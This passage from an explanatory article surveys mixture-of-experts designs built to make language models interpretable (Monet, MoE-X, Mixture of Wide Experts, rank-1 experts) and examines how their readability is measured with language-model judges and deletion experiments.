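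The always-active part also improved accuracy. With 256 active neurons in the smallest model, a pure mixture left 2.97% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained. When half of the neurons belonged to the always-active part, the figure fell to 2.28%. Boix-Adsera thinks this is because the combined design is easier to train. But the always-active part also makes his most accurate descriptions only partly sparse.

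His experiments show that a mixture can imitate these layers efficiently, but not that the layers contain those experts. He did not examine whether the experts have recognisable meanings. Sparsity also moves much of the complexity into the gate. For the largest of the three models, a gate for 100,000 experts has about 26 million parameters, three times as many as the original layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked whether a replacement's units correspond directly to the original neurons. In 13 public transcoders, they found that many of the active features in late layers were close copies of single neurons. The other features varied more between training runs and did not match the original layer's Jacobian. The most stable features were therefore copies of neurons the model already had, which suggests that neurons may be a better starting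 point than their reputation implies.

### Linear formulas without named inputs

All of these methods produce linear maps, but a linear map is easy to read only if its inputs and outputs mean something. In the flat-price example, the formula "2,000 times the floor area" is clear. If we replace floor area A and age B with P = A + B and Q = A − B, the same formula becomes 1,000P + 1,000Q. It is still linear, gives the same prices and has only two coefficients, but a buyer can't tell from it that age has no effect.

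People would describe flats by area and age rather than by P and Q because they know which quantities are natural, but they don't know which combinations of numbers in a residual stream are natural. Mathematical theories of these models suggest that the individual numbers should have no special significance. Researchers at Anthropic reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023 that this isn't quite true in practice. They tentatively attributed the exception to the training algorithm, so it doesn't show what the individual numbers represent.

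Size makes the problem worse. A linear expert for store sales has 31 coefficients and one output, while a full matrix from 768 inputs to 768 outputs has 589,824 entries. Reading them all at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 20 days, and each entry would show only how one unnamed number affects another.

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to name some directions, as Lindsey and colleagues did. The explanation then relies on a second trained model, which leaves out part of each vector and may lead to misleading names. Shah raised this problem with stacking one simplified description on another.

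Linearity is still useful when researchers care about one particular direction, such as one that represents whether a text is in Spanish. Multiplying that direction by a transform's matrix shows exactly how it affects the transform's output while the transform's weight stays the same. If the result is zero, the direction has no effect on the matrix's output, whatever else the input contains. Researchers would still have to check the gate, because the language of the text could determine whether the transform is active.

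## Language models trained with many small experts

A mixture of experts that imitates a trained layer may compute the same outputs in a different way from the layer. Training a language model with interpretable experts from the start avoids this problem, because the experts are then the model itself. Many current language models are already mixtures of experts, but their developers chose the design to save computation, and the experts are usually large neural networks.

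According to *Monet: Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers*, a LessWrong post that explains a research paper of the same name, a conventional mixture has 8 to 128 experts per layer, each as big as an ordinary MLP layer. If a token's vector has 2,048 numbers, each expert has 8,192 hidden units and about 34 million coefficients, whereas Helm-Burger hoped that people could soon understand modules of 500,000 coefficients. The post argues that such experts are hard to read because there are so few of them. Each has to handle many types of input, so it becomes polysemantic, like the neurons in an ordinary layer.

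### What ordinary experts specialize in

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that ordinary experts in existing models are less opaque than their size suggests. Across 12 models, they tested how well a single hidden unit could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and has a maximum of 1. In the mixtures, one unit was often nearly enough, while dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, needed several units to do as well. Single units detected concepts best in the mixtures that ran the smallest share of their experts. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts for each token, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs a quarter.

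The test somewhat favored the mixtures. Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer, and in a mixture also from any expert, so the mixtures had many more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the gate had sent to it. If nine in ten of those tokens fit the concept and the sample isn't rebalanced, a detector that always outputs "yes" has an F1 of 0.95 because of the gate's selection of tokens.

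The team then labeled whole experts automatically. For each of several hundred experts in three models, a language model read 20 passages in which the expert contributed strongly to the residual stream, along with the words the expert promoted there, and wrote a one-sentence label. A language model acting as judge then received the label with ten passages where the expert was active and ten where other experts were, and decided which passages fit the label. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, while a judge that always answers "yes" would score 0.67.

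The labels are narrower than "biology" or "programming". One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another completes the rules of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in small tasks, and that earlier researchers were partly right to describe them as specialists in either broad subjects or particular tokens.

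A label of this kind indicates roughly what an expert is for, but it isn't enough to work out the expert's output, which still comes from a neural network. *Sparse Transformer* also gives a less optimistic account of the units inside such models, describing them as still polysemantic.

### Monet: a quarter of a million experts from 1,024 halves

If experts are hard to interpret because there are too few of them, the obvious remedy is to use many more. PEER, an earlier design, arranged small experts on a grid and used one gate to choose the row and another to choose the column, so choosing experts took little computation. But it stored every expert separately, so memory limited how many it could have.

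In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) instead build experts from shared halves. In one version, the first half turns the token's vector into a few hidden units and the second turns those units into an output. Any first half can be combined with any second half, so 512 of each give 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts per layer. In the smallest model, a token's vector has 1,536 numbers and each expert has 12 hidden units, so each expert has about 37,000 coefficients. The experts in one layer would need almost 10 billion coefficients if they were stored separately, but the shared halves need about 19 million, the same as an ordinary MLP layer.

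The saving comes at the expense of the experts' independence. The weight of an expert is its row's weight multiplied by its column's. If a gate gives rows 3 and 8 weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and columns 5 and 9 weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it activates four experts:

| | Column 5 | Column 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 3 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Row 8 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

A gate meant to select only the experts at (3, 5) and (8, 9) would also select those at (3, 9) and (8, 5). Monet therefore uses several pairs of gates in parallel, and each pair can pick a different expert. Editing is still awkward because, as its author explains in the comments on the LessWrong post, one can't easily strengthen a single expert without affecting others in the same row and column. Each half of an expert is also shared by 512 experts, so changing its coefficients changes all of them.

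Park and colleagues trained Monet models with 850 million, 1.4 billion and 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. On standard benchmarks, they did about as well as conventional models of the same sizes trained on the same amount of text. The loss of accuracy that Shah and others expected from readable designs didn't appear in these tests. However, Monet doesn't save computation as mixtures of experts usually do, because it calculates every half of an expert for every token.

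There is weaker evidence that people can interpret the experts. The paper shows experts that respond to names of American states or to Bayesian statistics, but the post points out that the paper doesn't count how many of the 262,144 experts are this clear, so the examples could be the best ones. The deletion experiments are more systematic. When the team removed the experts associated with computer science, the model lost much of its knowledge of that subject and little of its knowledge of others. The team could also remove knowledge of one programming language and keep the rest. These results suggest that knowledge of different subjects is stored in different groups of experts, but they are weaker evidence of what any one expert in a group does.

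### MoE-X: sparse units inside large experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the experts large and tried to make their hidden units readable. They observed that a sparse mixture is equivalent to one very wide MLP layer containing every expert's hidden units, with each unit multiplied by its expert's weight, which is zero for unselected experts. In their early experiments, wider layers and sparser activity both made the units more readable, and a mixture seemed to offer width and sparsity with little compute.

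Two changes turn an ordinary mixture into their design, MoE-X. The experts use ReLUs, so many of their units are exactly zero. And the gate prefers the experts that will have the fewest active units. Counting active units directly would mean running every expert, so the gate estimates the count from a summary of the expert's coefficients. If mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the expert's coefficients on input i, the estimated share of active units is

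Φ(μ/σ), with μ = Σᵢ mᵢxᵢ and σ² = Σᵢ sᵢ²xᵢ²

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. For an expert with 2,048 units, a ratio μ/σ of −1 predicts about 325 active units and a ratio of −2 predicts about 47, so the gate would favour the expert with −2. This gate has no coefficients of its own to read. But someone who knows that it picks the quietest experts still doesn't know which kinds of text make an expert quiet.

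Chess allows a test of readability without relying on anyone's judgement, because the true board position is known at every move. Yang and colleagues trained small language models on the written moves of 16 million games. In the table, "coverage" is the F1 of the best single unit for detecting each fact about the board, averaged over many facts. "Reconstruction" measures how well the units together recover the board. Loss measures errors in predicting the next character, so lower is better. All the models use the same number of parameters per token.

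| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense model | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture (Switch) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet's units scored below the dense model's on this task, despite its many experts. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is the product of row and column weights, which keeps experts from acting separately. The result comes from one task and from a rival team's training runs, so it is a reason to ask for better evidence about Monet, not a refutation.

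An ordinary mixture with eight experts had nearly the same coverage as MoE-X. MoE-X's main advantage is in reconstruction, and most of that comes from the ReLUs, which raised the ordinary mixture's score from 0.734 to 0.829. The new gate added only 0.011 more. A plain wide layer may also compare better with MoE-X than the table indicates. In the team's early experiments, a dense model with 8,192 hidden units had a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table, though it used twice as many hidden units per token.

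*Sparse Transformer* helps separate the effects of width and sparsity, using a five-layer model trained on children's stories. The model isn't a mixture of experts, but each of its very wide MLP layers keeps only the eight most active units. A language model described the model's units, then used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a unit from passages that didn't. It was right 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 67% for an equally wide model without the eight-unit limit, and 61% for a narrower model that predicted text as well as the sparse one. So sparsity mattered much more than width, at least in that model.

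On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues trained models that use up to 555 million parameters per token. They report better perplexity than GPT-2, but their models have several times as many parameters and use about 50% more for each token. Compared with the ordinary mixture of the same size, which is a fairer baseline, MoE-X predicted text better in three of eight tests and worse in five, mostly by small margins. Its sparsity therefore seems to worsen prediction only slightly.

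The team had Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, describe 1,000 units and then test the descriptions. Descriptions of the smaller MoE-X's units did as well as those of features from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and descriptions of the medium-sized MoE-X's units did better. Running GPT-2 through the autoencoder raised perplexity on one dataset from 22.8 to 31.6. MoE-X avoids this increase because it uses its readable units directly to make predictions.

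### Mixture of Wide Experts: one output number each

MoE-X still sums its experts' outputs into one vector, as an ordinary mixture does, so their contributions are mixed together even if each expert has a narrow role.

In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), each expert in a language model computes one number, which goes to that expert's fixed position, or coordinate, in the layer's output. The model's vectors have 768 coordinates, and each layer has 768 experts. Each expert is a small neural network with eight hidden units and about 12,300 coefficients, and it takes the whole vector as input. For each token, the gate selects 38 experts, and the other 730 coordinates receive nothing from that layer.

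The team first tested the idea on an artificial task with 32 hidden causes, in which a model is given one noisy pattern produced by a cause and has to predict another. A dense model, an ordinary mixture and the new design predicted equally well. The gates of both mixtures learned to choose experts by cause to about the same degree. The causes became concentrated in separate parts of the output only in the new design, so this gain came from giving the experts separate places to write their output.

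They then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. Loss here is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

| Model | Parameters | Evaluation loss | Readability | Readability after rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense model | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |
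| Standard mixture | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 | 0.289 |

The three models do roughly the same amount of computation per token, with the standard mixture doing 3.3% more than the new design. Like the new design, the standard mixture has 768 tiny experts, which makes it very different from conventional mixtures with a few large ones. Its perplexity is about 9.2, compared with 11.2 for the new design and 11.6 for the dense model. In terms of loss, the new design achieves only about 15% of the standard mixture's improvement over the dense model. The standard mixture's extra parameters may explain some of the difference, but separate outputs seem to worsen performance considerably.

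The lead over the dense model also depends on the setup. In a 10-layer version trained on half as much text, the dense model had the lower loss (2.891 against 2.961). In wider models trained on 3 billion tokens, the dense model's loss was lower by 0.32. Mankash and colleagues found that adding layers and training for longer helped their design catch up. The losses in the table average two training runs per design, and the two runs of the new design had nearly the same loss.

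The rotation column shows whether individual coordinates have special meaning. A rotation mixes the coordinates without losing information, as P and Q mixed area and age in the flat-price example. In the dense model and the standard mixture of experts, the rotated coordinates were about as readable as the original ones. In the new design, rotation lowered readability from 0.523 to 0.384, so its individual coordinates do have special meaning. Before rotation, they scored about as well as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model (0.489). An autoencoder trained on the new design's own outputs scored 0.556.

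These low scores for the standard mixture don't contradict the findings of Herbst and colleagues, who studied entire experts and the units inside them. An expert can perform a narrow task and still write to the same coordinates as other experts.

How evenly the gate uses its experts also affects what they mean. The LessWrong post argues that experts can't each have a single meaning and also receive equal numbers of tokens, because some subjects come up much more often than others. An artificial test by Mankash and colleagues is consistent with this. With no penalty for uneven use, the gate's choices revealed almost nothing about which of 16 groups an example came from. A very small penalty made the choices informative, but one 500 times stronger removed most of that information and lowered accuracy.

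### How a language model scores readability

The final model of Mankash and colleagues has 14,592 coordinates, far more than people could examine for one paper. Their readability scores come from GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model that acted as judge for 100 coordinates in each of the 19 layers:

1. For each coordinate, the researchers find the token that activates it most in each of 1,024 new text sequences, and rank the results.
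2. The judge reads short passages around the top 20 tokens and describes what they have in common.
3. It rates how well this description fits the next 20 passages. Dividing the average rating by the maximum of 10 gives a raw score r.
4. It rates the same passages against a description written for a different coordinate, which gives a score q.
5. Readability is (r − q)/(1 − q).

The correction makes a large difference. The standard mixture has a higher raw score than the new design, 0.630 against 0.601. But descriptions borrowed from other coordinates scored 0.495 for the standard mixture and only 0.162 for the new design. More than half of the standard mixture's top passages were computer code, so a vague description such as "programming text" would fit many of its coordinates. The corrected scores are

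(0.630 − 0.495)/(1 − 0.495) = 0.27

(0.601 − 0.162)/(1 − 0.162) = 0.52

A different judge or a different selection of passages might change these numbers. The procedure uses only the strongest activations, so a coordinate could score well even if it responds to angles when strongly active and to something unrelated when weakly active. The team scored only one trained model of each design, so their margins of error cover variation between layers and coordinates but not between training runs. They list human ratings as future work, though *Sparse Transformer* cites research in which a similar automatic score agreed closely with human assessments.

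Scores from different papers aren't comparable because the judges and tests differ. For example, guessing scores 0.5 on the children's-story model, while a useless description scores zero on Mankash and colleagues' scale.

### When an expert is active and what it computes

All of these scores depend on descriptions of when a unit or expert is active, not what it does. Suppose one expert makes the word "degrees" more likely whenever a text mentions an angle, and another makes it less likely in the same texts. A judge who saw only the texts would describe both experts as active on "texts about angles", though their effects are opposite.

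The Mixture of Wide Experts has an advantage here because it is clear where each expert's output goes. But that output is one number in a vector that later layers and attention transform, so researchers have to intervene in the model to find its effect on the final prediction.

Mankash and colleagues tested the phrase "A right angle is 90", after which the model predicts "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. They set to zero four active coordinates whose descriptions all mentioned numbers or measurement. This changed the prediction more than zeroing almost any comparable set of four, but the probability fell only to 0.670. Across the model, 722 coordinates were active at that point, so these four explain a small part of the prediction.

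In a larger experiment, the coordinates' labels cast doubt on an apparent success in making the model refuse hazardous requests. The team built a detector for these requests from 15 coordinates, and added a stored pattern of seven coordinate values whenever the detector found one. The model then produced a word that could begin a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. A similar pattern had no effect on the dense model. In every test, however, the model was continuing the words "I am", and in all the successful cases the next word was "not". Six of the seven coordinates had labels about negation, auxiliary verbs and similar function words, so they may control grammar rather than any decision to refuse. The team didn't examine the rest of the response.

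Herbst and colleagues tested the function of whole experts. They used each label to generate sentences with a word that should activate the expert and a later word that it should promote, such as "the" and "room" in "the elephant in the room". For most sentences, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. The top eight is easy to reach, because only a small share of the experts run for any token and the others contribute nothing. On sentences written for other experts, the gate left the expert out 80% of the time. The labels therefore predict which experts the gate selects fairly well, and the experts' effects to some extent. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the labels as tentative summaries.

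### A bet on the smallest experts

The surest way to know what an expert computes is to make the expert very small. *Interpretable by Construction*, a LessWrong post subtitled "A Research Bet on SAE-like Expert Architectures", describes an attempt to do this. (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder.) The design builds on PEER and Monet but uses rank-1 experts, each of which reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another. The experts are grouped into pools, and a gate chooses both the pools and the experts within them.

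In the author's small models, pools of experts came to specialize in code, biomedical text or academic citations without anyone labelling the data. Individual experts are harder to interpret. The author calls interpretability by construction a guiding vision, "not a property I've demonstrated", and accepts that knowing what activates an expert isn't the same as knowing what it computes. The author doesn't yet claim that individual experts have only one meaning, or that an expert's function explains its effect on the output.

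A commenter also raised the concern that experts could have different meanings in combination. For example, one expert active alone might stand for "dog", another alone for "cat", and both together for "bird". Studying each expert separately would not reveal the meaning "bird". Training only for good predictions encourages such combinations because they let the same number of experts represent more concepts. The author agreed that this was possible, since up to 12 experts can be active in each layer for each token, and proposed checking whether pairs of experts are active together more or less often than expected by chance.

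That check could raise false alarms. Experts for "law" and "Latin" would often be active together, even if each had only one meaning, because lawyers use Latin phrases. A more informative test would compare texts where both are active with texts where only one is. The same problem affects Monet and the Mixture of Wide Experts, where many experts are active at once. A score computed one coordinate at a time can't detect it.

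### What researchers have tested at scale

The models with new, more readable designs are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Monet is the largest, with 4.1 billion parameters. The Mixture of Wide Experts has 274 million, and its authors measured readability only on a mix of science and code. The rank-1 experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters and ran for less than a day on one or two graphics processors. Their author wants to see the approach work with at least 8 billion parameters before trusting it with hundreds of billions.

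Experiments on small models can't establish how the trade-off between accuracy and readability changes with size. *Sparse Transformer* estimates from 35 small models that cutting the number of active units per layer from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Large mixtures already expand their layers by more than that, so very sparse models might not have to predict worse. But the estimate comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories. The Mixture of Wide Experts improved relative to the dense model when it was made deeper and worsened relative to it when it was made wider, so results at one size don't reliably predict results at another.

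Evidence from models that people use concerns ordinary mixtures of experts. Herbst and colleagues labelled models with up to 30 billion parameters but lacked the computing resources to include the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3. They expect similar results for those models because they run a similarly small share of their experts.

Reading such a model would also take a lot of work. Mankash and colleagues had a language model label all but 30 of their 14,592 coordinates. A single layer of Monet has 18 times as many experts, which is more than half of the 500,000 modules Helm-Burger imagined for an entire future system. At that scale, language models would do the reading too, and people would have to decide how much to trust their descriptions.
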